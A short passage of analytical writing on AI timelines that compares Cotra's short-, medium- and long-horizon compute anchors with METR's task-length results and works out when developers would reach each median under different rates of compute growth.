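These are dates when developers would reach a given amount of effective compute, not forecasts of transformative AI. They also show why METR's results can't rule out the short-horizon anchor. Alexander suggests the results do rule it out, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds. But the anchor describes the length of training data points, and developers had not reached its median compute by early 2025.

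If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the choice between short and long horizons changes the date by seven years, compared with about 24 under Cotra's assumptions. The seven-year gap assumes that this growth continues throughout. Crox expects physical compute to keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, because the next generation of training runs would need data centres costing each company hundreds of billions of dollars. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and 2.2-fold a year after that, as Cotra assumes, developers would still reach the short-horizon median in 2027, but they wouldn't reach the medium-horizon median until 2033 or the long-horizon median until 2043.
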